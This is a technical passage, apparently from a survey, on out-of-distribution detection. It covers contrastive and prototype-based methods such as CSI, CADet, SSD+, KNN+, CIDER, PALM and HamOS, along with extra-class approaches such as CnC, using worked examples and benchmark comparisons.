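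For a view x, let x₊ be the other view of the same image (the positive) and x₁, x₂, … the views of other images (the negatives). With sim(a, b) for the cosine of the angle between z(a) and z(b), the loss is

ℓ(x) = −log [exp(sim(x, x₊)/τ) / (exp(sim(x, x₊)/τ) + Σ_j exp(sim(x, x_j)/τ))]

This is an ordinary classification loss in which the classes are the candidate views and the correct class is the positive view. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives.

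Take a dog photograph with one positive at a similarity of 0.8 and two negatives, a cat at 0.2 and a truck at −0.1. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are

- positive: exp(1.6) = 4.95
- cat: exp(0.4) = 1.49
- truck: exp(−0.2) = 0.82

The positive's share is 4.95 / 7.26 = 68%, so the loss is 0.38. If another dog with a similarity of 0.7 replaces the cat, the share falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. The network can reduce this loss by encoding what distinguishes one dog from another, which classification does not require. In a batch of 512 images, each view has one positive and 1,022 negatives, many of which may belong to the same class as the view.

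The random changes determine what the network can ignore. If they alter the colours, the network can't rely on exact colours to match two views. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, trained SimCLR on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and got an average AUROC of 87.9%. This fell to 78.8% without colour changes and to 55.7% without cropping. Two uncropped views have the same layout, which probably makes them too easy to match.

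### CSI: shifted copies as negatives

Earlier work had found that SimCLR can learn worse features for classification if rotation is one of its random changes, because the network then has to treat an upright and an upside-down dog as the same. Tack and colleagues do the opposite and treat rotated copies as negatives. Their method, contrasting shifted instances (CSI), works as follows:

1. Turn each of 128 images by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which gives a batch of 512.
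2. Make two random views of each, 1,024 in total.
3. Apply the contrastive loss. The only positive for a view is the other view of the same image in the same orientation. The six views of that image in other orientations are negatives, as are all views of other images.
4. Add a head that predicts the orientation, and add its classification loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight.

The rotated copies serve as pseudo-outliers that are easy to make. This assumes that features which separate upright dogs from rotated dogs will also help separate dogs from unfamiliar objects.

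The score begins with a quantity that works for any contrastive network:

s(x) = max_m sim(x, x_m) · ‖z(x)‖

where x_m runs over the training images. The first factor is the similarity to the nearest training image and the second is the length of the vector. For example, a dog with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 20 scores 18, while a wolf with 0.8 and 15 scores 12.

The length helps, which is surprising because the loss depends only on angles. Tack and colleagues suspect that making vectors longer is an easy way to bring two views closer in angle. If two vectors of length 4 are 2 units apart, their cosine is 0.875. At length 20 and the same distance, it is 0.995. If they are right, training would lengthen the vectors of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. On one-class CIFAR-10, similarity alone gave an AUROC of 90.1%, length alone 92.7% and their product 93.3%.

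To compute the full CSI score, the detector rotates the test image to each of the four orientations and computes s for each copy, comparing it with training images in the same orientation. It also adds the orientation head's logit for the correct orientation. It first divides each part by its average on the training data so that no orientation dominates. The detector repeats this for several random views and averages the results. Using 40 views instead of four raised the AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1%. The detector can save memory by replacing the training images with cluster centres, and using one centre per 100 images lowered the AUROC by about 0.1 points.

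Tack and colleagues tested which shifts are worth using. They first measured the "OOD-ness" of each shift, which is the AUROC plain SimCLR achieves when separating original images from shifted ones. They then added each shift to training, either as another random change (so shifted copies count as positives) or as a source of negatives. The last two columns give the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10, where plain SimCLR reached 87.9%.

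| Shift | OOD-ness | As positives | As negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter (Sobel) | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Part of the image removed | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Image parts rearranged | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |

All six shifts helped as negatives, and the two that SimCLR detected most easily helped the most. Among the other four, ease of detection was only loosely related to the benefit. For rotation, both parts of the training contributed to the result. Contrasting the copies without the orientation head gave 91.6%, and using the orientation head without the contrastive loss gave 88.6%.

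Averaging over nine unfamiliar classes obscures how hard some pairs are to separate. A CSI network trained only on cats separated them from dogs with an AUROC of just 67.0%. One trained only on dogs did better against cats, at 90.3%, but reached only 76.6% against horses. Training with rotated cat images evidently doesn't give the network all the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

### When a shift fails

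A photograph of a dog looks unusual when rotated, because photographers usually hold the camera upright, but a rotated photograph of gravel looks like any other. If rotation leaves the distribution of ID images unchanged, no network can predict the orientation better than chance. The best possible orientation head then gives each of the four rotations a probability of 25% and has the same loss, log 4 ≈ 1.39, on every image.

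The density ratio between the ID images and these pseudo-outliers is 1 everywhere, so it can't rank images. The contrastive loss may even hurt detection, because it pushes apart copies of the same texture in different orientations. The network then has to record orientation, which doesn't help distinguish familiar textures from unfamiliar ones.

Tack and colleagues confirmed this using a texture dataset as ID and textile images as OOD. CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with Gaussian noise did better, because noise does change how a texture looks. The same problem may arise with aerial photographs and factory inspection images of steel surfaces. Measuring OOD-ness requires only ID images, so a user can check for the problem before training CSI.

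Tack and colleagues found that adding real outliers to this method as negatives made detection worse. They explain that the contrastive loss then also separates the outliers from one another, which is unnecessary for detection.

### How much do shifted copies add?

The ablations above used one class at a time. Chen, Gui and Fan (2023), in *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained plain SimCLR and CSI on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, without labels. Both methods based the score on the product of similarity and length. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

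| OOD dataset | SimCLR | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.5 | 99.7 |
| Scenes, faulty resizing | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| Scenes, corrected | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 85.9 | 82.5 |

CSI leads on four datasets, but two of them contain artefacts from faulty resizing. Tack and colleagues discovered the fault themselves and showed that a score measuring only the smoothness of an image reached 95.7% on the faulty scenes but 44.1% on the corrected ones. On the corrected versions, SimCLR leads CSI, by 4.5 points on scenes. The large benefit of shifted copies in one-class detection therefore doesn't seem to carry over reliably to data with several classes.

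SimCLR treats photographs of two different dogs as negatives and pushes them apart, although outliers would be easier to notice if the dogs formed a compact group. Chen and colleagues therefore group the training images into ten clusters during training and pull each image towards its cluster. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 90.5% to 91.2%, and on the blends from 85.9% to 87.2%.

### CADet: comparing an image with itself

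Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, keep the plain contrastive loss and change only the score. They make 50 random views of the test image and compute two averages. The first, m_in, is the similarity of these views to one another. The second, m_out, is their similarity to views of 300 held-out ID images. The score is

S(x) = m_in + γ · m_out

Both averages should be lower for an unfamiliar image. The network has learned to match views of training images, so it should match views of an unfamiliar image less well. The unfamiliar image should also lie further from the ID data. The weight γ gives both parts the same variance on a second set of ID images, so the method needs no outliers for tuning.

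With ImageNet as ID, m_out is better than m_in at separating unknown classes. On ImageNet-O, a set designed to be hard for ImageNet detectors, m_out is about 1.1 standard deviations lower than on ID images, while m_in is only about 0.3 lower. m_in matters more for adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. CADet detected these with an average AUROC of 96.1%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that CSI is poorly suited to this task because adversarial changes typically make the vectors longer, which raises the CSI score.

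CADet scored 82.3% on ImageNet-O, slightly above the best of nine post-hoc detectors that used label-trained features. It scored 83.4% on plants from the iNaturalist collection, where most of those detectors did better, probably because the backgrounds of the plant photographs resemble those in ImageNet, according to Guille-Escuret and colleagues. A background helps to match two views of a photograph, so contrastive training encourages the network to record it, even though it is of little use for identifying the class. Computing 50 views of every test image also takes a lot of computation, though fewer views may work nearly as well.

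Contrastive detection can be used on graphs as well as photographs. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that learns from unlabelled ID graphs and detects unfamiliar ones.

### What contrastive features miss

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with MoCo, another contrastive method that uses no labels. They scored both with a Mahalanobis distance that used the class labels. MoCo's AUROC was slightly higher on house numbers (90.8% against 89.1%) but clearly lower on CIFAR-100 (78.4% against 87.5%). When they replaced the distance with a density estimate that ignored the labels, MoCo's AUROC fell to about 57% on both datasets.

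Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that contrastive features learned without labels suit far-OOD but not near-OOD detection. This seems too strong, because Chen and colleagues reached 90.5% on CIFAR-100 with plain SimCLR, also without labels. Keshtmand and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, which removes the length that Tack and colleagues found so useful, and trained for 300 passes through the data rather than 1,000. These choices probably explain some of the weak near-OOD results.

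A theoretical objection applies to any score and any length of training. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider an input made of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The self-supervised task depends only on x₁, while the class labels depend only on x₂. They prove that a representation z which retains just enough information for the task satisfies

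I(x₂; z) = 0

Such a representation contains no information about the classes, so no detector built on it can identify a new class. Choosing different classes as ID doesn't help, because selecting images by x₂ gives no information about x₁. Yang and colleagues call this failure "label blindness".

In one example, a network trained with SimCLR on photographs of faces has to flag unfamiliar facial expressions. Two views of one photograph show the same person, hair and lighting, so the network can match them without using the expression. A map of the image regions that influenced the network's features showed little response around the eyebrows and mouth.

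Standard benchmarks can hide this failure because their OOD images usually come from another dataset and differ in many ways besides class. Yang and colleagues propose the Adjacent OOD test, which randomly splits the classes of a single dataset into ID and OOD. They report that existing self-supervised detectors fail on such tests when the labels have little to do with the learning task.

Strict independence is rare, and trained networks usually retain more than the minimum. On CIFAR-10 the labels are far from independent of the contrastive task, since Tack and colleagues found that a linear classifier on SimCLR features learned without labels was about 90% accurate. The risk is greater for faces, where a small part of the image determines the class. Training with expression labels would force the network to encode mouths and eyebrows, but only in the detail needed to distinguish the known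 expressions.

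## Features learned by supervised contrast and class prototypes

Without labels, contrastive learning pushes apart the features of photographs of two different dogs. The supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020 for classification, uses labels to correct this. For each image, it counts every other image of the same class as a positive, along with a second view of the same image.

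### Pulling classes together and pushing them apart

For a view i, let P_i be the other views in the batch with the same label, and scale every vector z to length 1, so that z_i·z_j is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues (2023), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, write the loss as the sum of a tightness term and a contrast term:

ℓ_i = −(1/|P_i|) · Σ_{p in P_i} z_i·z_p/τ + log Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j/τ)

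The tightness term falls as a view moves closer to the rest of its class. The contrast term falls as the view moves away from all other views, and the closest views affect it most.

In the previous section's example, a dog photograph had a similarity of 0.8 to its second view, 0.7 to another dog and −0.1 to a truck, with τ = 0.5. Suppose the similarity to the other dog rises to 0.8. Without labels, that dog is a negative and the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.77, whereas with labels it is a positive and the loss falls from 0.79 to 0.77.

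*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) uses a version of this loss that averages over the positives inside the logarithm instead of outside it. The pull on each positive therefore grows with its similarity to the anchor. At τ = 0.5, the loss pulls a dog image with similarity 0.8 about 2.7 times as strongly as one with similarity 0.3, so this version puts less pressure on unusual members of a class.

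### Room on the sphere

Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, usually in 128 dimensions. If each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes occupied everything within 30° of its centre, together they would cover less than one part in 10^38 of the surface. If the vector for an image of a wolf were placed at random, it would almost certainly land far from every class.

A network computes a wolf's vector with the same filters it uses for dogs and cats, so the wolf tends to land near those classes or between them. Tight classes help because the detector can draw its threshold close around each one. Wide separation helps with inputs that land between classes because they are then farther from the centres. The midpoint between the dog and cat centres is 30° from each when the centres are 60° apart, and 45° when they are 90° apart.

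SupCon does little to push classes as far as 90° apart. Suppose each class has shrunk to a point and all ten are equally far apart. At τ = 0.1, a common setting, increasing the angle between them from 60° to 90° lowers the loss by only about 0.06, because the negatives already contribute very little to it. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a network with SupCon on CIFAR-10 and found an average angle of 29.86° between ID and OOD images.

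Separating the classes does not help if a wolf gets the same feature vector as the dogs, and tightening the classes can cause this. The tightness term is lowest when all dogs have the same vector, so it rewards the network for discarding differences between dogs, such as leg length. If leg length is what distinguishes wolves from dogs, as in the previous section's example, the network maps the wolf to the dog class, and the detector accepts it more confidently the tighter that class is.

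### SSD+: one Gaussian for all classes

Sehwag and colleagues first built a detector called SSD from contrastive features learned without labels. SSD+ is the version trained with SupCon. After training, it scales each feature z to length 1 and computes a Mahalanobis distance to a single mean μ, using the covariance Σ of all the training features together:

S(x) = −(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The inverse of Σ gives less weight to the directions in which the training features vary most, which are likely to be the directions that separate the classes. The score therefore depends mainly on directions in which all the classes look alike, so one cluster can be enough for ten classes even though the mean of dogs and trucks resembles neither. Sehwag and colleagues checked each direction separately, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and found that the directions with the most variance were the least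 useful for detection.

A single Gaussian fitted to all classes can miss outliers that lie between them. If dogs lie at 1 and cats at −1 along some direction, their mean is 0, so a wolf at 0 is rated more typical in that direction than any dog or cat.

Labels improved most of the results. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 90.6% for SSD to 93.4% for SSD+. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 94.9% to 98.2%. SSD+ averaged 92.4% over four pairs of datasets, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier detector in the comparison, which used a network four times as wide, and 88.6% for outlier exposure (OE).

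The lead over the earlier detector depends on using a different score for the hardest pair, CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance reached 72.1% on this pair, but Sehwag and colleagues report 78.3% in their main comparison, which they obtained by training a small classifier on the features and using its softmax probabilities. If they had used the 72.1% result, the average would be 90.9%.

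Another of their experiments helps show whether the features of unknown images had become indistinguishable from those of the known classes. They took five images from each class of the OOD dataset, fitted a second Gaussian to them, and scored each test image by the difference between its distances to the two Gaussians. This raised the AUROC on the hardest pair to 84.1%. Only the score changed, so the features must have contained information about the unknown classes that the ID-only distance missed. However, a detector in use wouldn't have examples of the unknown classes in advance.

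### KNN+: the same features without the Gaussian

Sun and colleagues also train with SupCon but score each input by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training features, a combination they call KNN+. A wolf whose features lie halfway between those of dogs and cats is no longer missed, because it is far from all training features.

On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets fell from 29.2% with an ordinary classifier's features to 11.1% with SupCon features (KNN+). SSD+ reached 16.5% on the same network, though Sun and colleagues describe its score as using one Gaussian per class, unlike the original method. With CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set, KNN+ still accepted 38.8% of images as in-distribution, and SSD+ accepted 45.5%.

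The gap was wider with ImageNet as ID, where the FPR95 was 38.5% for KNN+ and 63.2% for SSD+. Sun and colleagues explain that a Gaussian fits less well when there are many complex classes. But supervised contrast raised the FPR95 on textures, from 10.9% with ordinary features to 15.6%. Searching only a random 1% of the training images reduces the memory needed, and the average FPR95 was still 39.2%.

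One choice that matters for the distance is to scale every feature to length 1. Without this scaling, the FPR95 on ImageNet was about 61 points higher. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, and distances grow with length, so an unscaled ID feature can be more isolated than an OOD one. For example, two features 30° apart are 10.4 units from each other if both have length 20, but only 5.2 units if both have length 10.

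The other choice is which layer's features to use for detection. SupCon compares images using the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which reduces the feature to 128 numbers. Sun and colleagues got better detection from the feature before the head, probably because it retains more information. Using this earlier feature may also limit the damage from collapse, since training only requires images of dogs to have similar features after the head.

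Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule matches the best possible classifier if OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare. This is a version of the uniform-noise assumption from the section on real outliers, applied to features instead of pixels. It fails if OOD features cluster near an ID class, for example if the features of wolves cluster next to those of dogs.

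### CIDER: a loss for the space between classes

Ming and colleagues add the incentive that SupCon lacks. Their method, CIDER, gives each class c a prototype μ_c, a vector of length 1 that represents the class, and trains the network with two losses. The compactness loss treats the similarities to the C prototypes as logits:

L_comp = −(1/N) · Σ_i log [exp(z_i·μ_{y_i}/τ) / Σ_c exp(z_i·μ_c/τ)]

The dispersion loss involves only the prototypes:

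L_dis = (1/C) · Σ_c log [(1/(C − 1)) · Σ_{c′≠c} exp(μ_c·μ_{c′}/τ)]

The total loss is L_dis + 2 · L_comp. The compactness loss, L_comp, fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution to each class. This distribution is the spherical counterpart of a round Gaussian, and 1/τ sets how tightly it concentrates around the class prototype.

The dispersion loss continues to push classes apart as the angles between them grow. If all the prototypes are at the same angle θ to one another, the loss equals cos θ/τ. With τ = 0.1, going from 60° to 90° lowers the loss from 5 to 0, compared with the reduction of 0.06 in SupCon. The lowest possible value for ten classes is −1.11, at 96.4°, because ten directions can't all be further apart than that.

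Computing the prototypes exactly would mean averaging over all the training images again and again. CIDER instead updates a prototype whenever it processes an image of that class:

μ_c ← normalise(α · μ_c + (1 − α) · z)

At test time, the score is again the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for KNN+ and 67.2% for SSD+. The average AUROC improved much less, from 86.1% for KNN+ to 87.7%.

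Most of the gain came from three datasets. On LSUN, a collection of scenes, FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2%, and there were also large improvements on house numbers and textures. On Places365, another scene collection, FPR95 hardly changed (80.7% to 79.6%), while AUROC fell from 77.6% to 73.4%. Ming and colleagues motivate dispersion with the example of a fox whose features fall between those of cats and dogs, but the five datasets in this comparison contain scenes, textures and house numbers, so they don't test detection of unfamiliar animals.

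### PALM: several prototypes per class

One prototype may be too few for a varied class. Suppose close-ups of dogs' faces and side views of running dogs form two groups 40° apart. A single prototype midway between them is 20° from each, and a region around it large enough to include both groups also includes the empty space between them, where the features of a wolf image might fall. Two prototypes with small regions around them would exclude that space.

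Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give every class K prototypes p_1^c, …, p_K^c. Their method, PALM, starts with random prototypes, assigns each training image to the prototypes of its class with weights w, and updates the prototypes as moving averages. The main loss replaces each similarity in the compactness loss with a weighted sum:

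L_MLE = −(1/N) · Σ_i log [Σ_k w_{i,k}^{y_i} · exp(p_k^{y_i}·z_i/τ) / Σ_c Σ_k w_{i,k}^c · exp(p_k^c·z_i/τ)]

If the weights for each class add up to 1 and all of its prototypes coincide, this loss is the same as CIDER's compactness loss. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Lu and colleagues explain that this second loss acts on the network mainly through the images whose vectors are averaged to form the prototypes.

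The two losses partly conflict, because the prototypes are useful only if they represent different kinds of dog, but the second loss is lower when they are similar. A weight λ balances the two losses.

PALM detects out-of-distribution inputs by applying a distance score to the feature before the projection head. Lu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 93.82% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, which they describe as the best result at the time.

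### HamOS, and what the angles show

A later comparison is less favourable to PALM. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained existing classifiers for 20 more passes with each method. PALM had a higher FPR95 than CIDER on CIFAR-10 (32.3% against 16.3%) and CIFAR-100 (55.1% against 49.6%). It did slightly better than CIDER only on ImageNet.

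This probably understates how well the methods perform with full training. In the same comparison, brief training with KNN+ on CIFAR-100 gave an FPR95 of 61.3%, worse than the 57.0% from the nearest-neighbour score on the original classifier. Contrastive networks usually train for hundreds of passes, and PALM must also learn groups within each class. Still, PALM's advantage evidently depends on how it is trained.

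Li and Zhang's own method, HamOS, keeps CIDER's loss and adds pseudo-outliers between the classes. It makes them as follows:

1. Take two neighbouring classes, such as dogs and cats, and start at the midpoint of their prototypes.
2. Measure how unfamiliar a point is by its average distance to the k-th nearest training vector in each of the two classes.
3. Move the point with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that gives it momentum, like a ball rolling over a landscape. The method favours unfamiliar points, and the momentum lets each move cover a long distance.
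4. Reject any move to a place where some class is much more likely than at the starting point.

The points visited along the way serve as outliers. Training should make each of them an unlikely member of every class, which in practice means equal class probabilities, as in OE. (The loss as Li and Zhang print it has the opposite sign, so minimising it would pull an outlier towards one class.)

HamOS also keeps an ordinary classification layer, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.2% for the original classifier. HamOS had a lower FPR95 than CIDER on all three ID datasets, though only slightly lower on ImageNet (44.6% against 46.3%).

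Li and Zhang measured the angles that each method produces. The FPR95 column gives their results for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Between classes | Within a class | Between ID and OOD | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 53.7° | 15.9° | 20.6° | 18.5% |
| CIDER | 95.5° | 34.7° | 59.0° | 16.3% |
| PALM | 93.7° | 40.9° | 53.1° | 32.3% |
| HamOS | 86.5° | 34.7° | 78.7° | 10.5% |

CIDER separates the classes almost as far as is possible for ten classes. But its classes are also more than twice as wide as those of SSD+, which helps explain why FPR95 improves so little even though the angle to OOD images nearly triples. The ratio of OOD images' distance from a class to the width of that class matters more than the distance alone. This ratio is 2.3 for HamOS, 1.7 for CIDER and 1.3 for both PALM and SSD+.

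Ming and colleagues consider dispersion between classes crucial for detection. HamOS's classes are closer together than CIDER's, yet it detects OOD images better, which counts against a strong version of that claim. In the HamOS paper, Li and Zhang conclude that neither dispersion nor compactness is a straightforward measure of how well a network separates ID from OOD images. Moving the classes apart creates space between them, but the pseudo-outliers also train the network to use that space for detection.

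### PSupCon: prototypes as the classifier

Nearest-neighbour scores require a store of training features. Seifi and colleagues avoid this by learning prototypes that also serve as the classifier. Their method, PSupCon, applies SupCon after the projection head and adds a second loss to the features f before it:

L_P = −(1/N) · Σ_i f_i·θ_{y_i}

The features f and the prototypes θ all have length 1. For fixed features, the best prototype for a class is simply the average of its features, scaled to length 1. The classifier assigns an image to the nearest prototype, and the score is the maximum logit:

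S(x) = max_c f·θ_c

L_P contains only a tightness term. On its own, it would be lowest if the network mapped every image and every prototype to the same point, which would make classification and detection impossible. The contrast term in SupCon prevents this. Seifi and colleagues gave L_P a weight of 0.1 in their experiments.

PSupCon detects most far-OOD images much better than an ordinary classifier, but near-OOD images remain hard. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its AUROC was 73.1%, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary classifier. Pulling each class's features closer together may discard details that distinguish the class from similar unknown ones, which would explain this result, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

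### LogitNorm: normalising without contrast

All of these methods fix the length of the vectors used in training. LogitNorm (Wei et al., 2022) does the same for an ordinary classifier's logits, without using positives or prototypes.

The usual classification loss can be lowered by making a network's logits larger, even when the answer is already right. The dog photograph from the first section had logits of 10 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for the other classes, which gives a loss of 0.0071. Doubling all the logits lowers the loss to 0.00005 without changing their relative sizes. A network can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident, and it may become more confident about wolves as well.

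LogitNorm divides the vector of logits f by its length ‖f‖ before computing the loss:

L = −log [exp(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k exp(f_k/(τ‖f‖))]

Doubling the logits no longer changes the loss, so the network can lower it only by changing their proportions. The temperature τ is necessary because the logits in a vector of length 1 can't differ by much. With ten classes, the highest possible probability for the correct class is 24% at τ = 1 and above 99.9% at τ = 0.1.

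Seifi and colleagues compare methods after 100 epochs of training. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm performs about as well as SSD+, with an average FPR95 of 25.9% against 26.2%, but on CIFAR-100 it does much worse, at 76.7% against 62.2%. So controlling the length may account for much of the benefit with ten distinct classes, but apparently not with a hundred finer ones. The comparison may also be unfair to SSD+, because supervised contrastive training usually takes longer to converge.

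### Contrastive fine-tuning for text

Contrastive learning without labels relies on random changes such as cropping, which have no obvious equivalent for text. With labels, two different texts of the same class can form a positive pair, so these changes aren't needed. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) use such pairs to fine-tune pretrained transformers, which are language models already trained on a large body of text. They add a contrastive loss to the usual classification loss and train only on ID texts.

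They try SupCon, but point out that its gradients become very small once the classes are moderately far apart. Their alternative uses squared distances between features h, without scaling them to length 1. For a text i, the loss is the sum of two averages, the first over texts p of the same class and the second over texts n of other classes:

ℓ_i = mean_p ‖h_i − h_p‖² + mean_n max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)

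The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. If ξ is 4, a sports article and a political article add a penalty when their squared distance is 3, but not when it is 5. To avoid the penalty, the network has to place every pair from different classes further apart than the most distant pair from the same class. Because the margin is computed from the batch, no outliers are needed to tune it.

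Zhou and colleagues found that this loss generally worked best with the Mahalanobis distance, using one mean per class, and they describe the resulting detection as near-perfect. Some of that success may come from the pretrained transformer rather than the contrastive loss, because the transformer's pretraining text probably covered many topics outside the ID classes.

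## Adding an extra class for unknown inputs

The classifiers described so far have one output per known class, so a detector has to infer from their features or logits whether an image is unfamiliar. A more direct approach is to add an output for unfamiliar images (an eleventh class for CIFAR-10) and train it like any other class. This class needs training examples, which must be synthetic when no real outliers are available.

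### The loss contains an energy detector

Let f_1 to f_K be the logits of the known classes and g the logit of the extra class. The softmax now covers all K+1 logits, and every outlier x′ has the label K+1:

L = −log p_y(x) − α · log p_{K+1}(x′)

The weight α is usually 1. This is the ordinary classification loss, so no special training code is needed.

The probability of the extra class is

p_{K+1} = exp(g) / (exp(g) + Σ_k exp(f_k))

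where the sum covers only the known classes. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(g) gives

p_{K+1} = 1 / (1 + exp(log Σ_k exp(f_k) − g)) = σ(g − log Σ_k exp(f_k))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function. The log-sum-exp term is the energy score S(x) from the first section. A detector that flags an input when p_{K+1} exceeds δ therefore flags it when

S(x) < g(x) − log(δ / (1 − δ))

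An ordinary energy detector compares S(x) with one fixed threshold. Here the threshold includes g(x), which the network computes separately for each input.

For example, take three known classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 and an extra class with logit 1.5. The exponentials of the known logits add up to 11.11, so the energy score is 2.41. The extra logit minus the energy score is 1.5 − 2.41 = −0.91, and the sigmoid of that is 0.29. The softmax gives the extra class the same probability, 4.48 / (4.48 + 11.11) = 0.29.

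Whether this improves on the energy score depends on how g varies between inputs. The dog photograph and the wolf from the first section had energy scores of 10.007 and 6.007. If g is 8 for both, the extra class gets a probability of 12% for the dog and 88% for the wolf. If g is 10 for the dog and 6 for the wolf, both get 50% and the detector can't separate them. Training on outliers has to keep g from falling along with the other logits.

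The loss for an ID image also splits into two parts. If q_y is the probability of the correct class in a softmax over the K known classes alone, then p_y = q_y · (1 − p_{K+1}), so

−log p_y(x) = −log q_y(x) − log(1 − p_{K+1}(x))

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second part, together with the outlier term, is the loss of a two-class discriminator that separates ID images from outliers. A classifier with an extra class therefore combines an ordinary classifier and a discriminator, both trained on the same features.

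Like the discriminators in the section on real outliers, the extra class may therefore confidently accept unfamiliar inputs that differ from its training outliers. Using the largest known-class probability, (1 − p_{K+1}) · max_k q_k, as the score can provide some of OE's protection, but the methods below mostly use p_{K+1} alone.

The extra class does have an advantage over OE, because training on an outlier changes fewer of the known classes' logits. Suppose the wolf, with logits of 6 for dog, 1 for cat and −4 for the rest, is a training outlier and g starts at 0. The gradient of the outlier term is −0.998 for g, 0.991 for the dog logit and 0.007 for the cat logit. A training step therefore raises g, lowers the dog logit and barely affects the others. OE would also lower the dog logit, but it would raise the other nine.

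### Patched and corrupted images

Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, make pseudo-outliers from the training images alone. Their method, CnC, works as follows:

1. Take two training images from different classes, such as a dog and a cat.
2. Cut a rectangle out of the dog image and fill it with the same region of the cat image. The rectangle covers a share 1 − λ of the image, so with λ = 0.75 it is half as wide and half as high as the image.
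3. Apply a corruption such as noise, blur, fog, snow or JPEG compression, at a random severity from 1 to 5.
4. Give the result the label K+1, and train on equal numbers of pseudo-outliers and ID images.

Patching is meant to produce images between the classes, while corruption is meant to spread pseudo-outliers around each class and beyond the region that the training images span. This geometric description is only approximate. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe a patched image as a convex combination of the two originals, but a convex combination would lie on the straight line between them. If two images of two pixels each have the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), a patched image could have the values (0, 1), which isn't on that line.

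They compared CnC with other ways of making examples for the extra class, using CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and the same type of network throughout. These are some of the results, with FPR95 averaged over the OOD datasets.

| Examples for the extra class | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Images with a random part erased | 58.1% |
| Two images blended (Mixup) | 39.4% |
| Images with Gaussian noise | 28.5% |
| Patched images (CutMix) | 16.8% |
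| Corrupted images | 2.0% |
| Patched, then corrupted (CnC) | 1.6% |

Corruption accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The gap of 0.4 points between the last two rows is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.8 points across CnC's own training runs. In a two-dimensional example, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured the area without training data that a network still assigned to the known classes. It was 5.65 for an ordinary classifier, 8.20 with patching alone, 0.40 with corruption alone and 0.37 with both. Patching helped more in a test with CIFAR-100 as ID and cropped TinyImageNet images as OOD, where FPR95 fell from 3.3% with corruption alone to 0.3% with CnC. Applying corruption before patching gave 5.2%.

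The extra class evidently depends heavily on pseudo-outliers that still show a known class. When λ was drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 0.2%, but restricting λ to between 0.1 and 0.9 raised it to 15.9%. The restriction excludes images in which the patch covers less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the area, which are nearly complete photographs of a dog or a cat with some corruption added.

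This makes the classifier likely to reject known classes under covariate shift. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on dogs and horses from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, CnC flagged 78.5% of the dogs and 73.3% of the horses, compared with 37.7% and 24.1% for the MSP of an ordinary classifier. They count this as successful detection of a domain shift, but for a user who wants a painted dog labelled "dog", it means many more false alarms.

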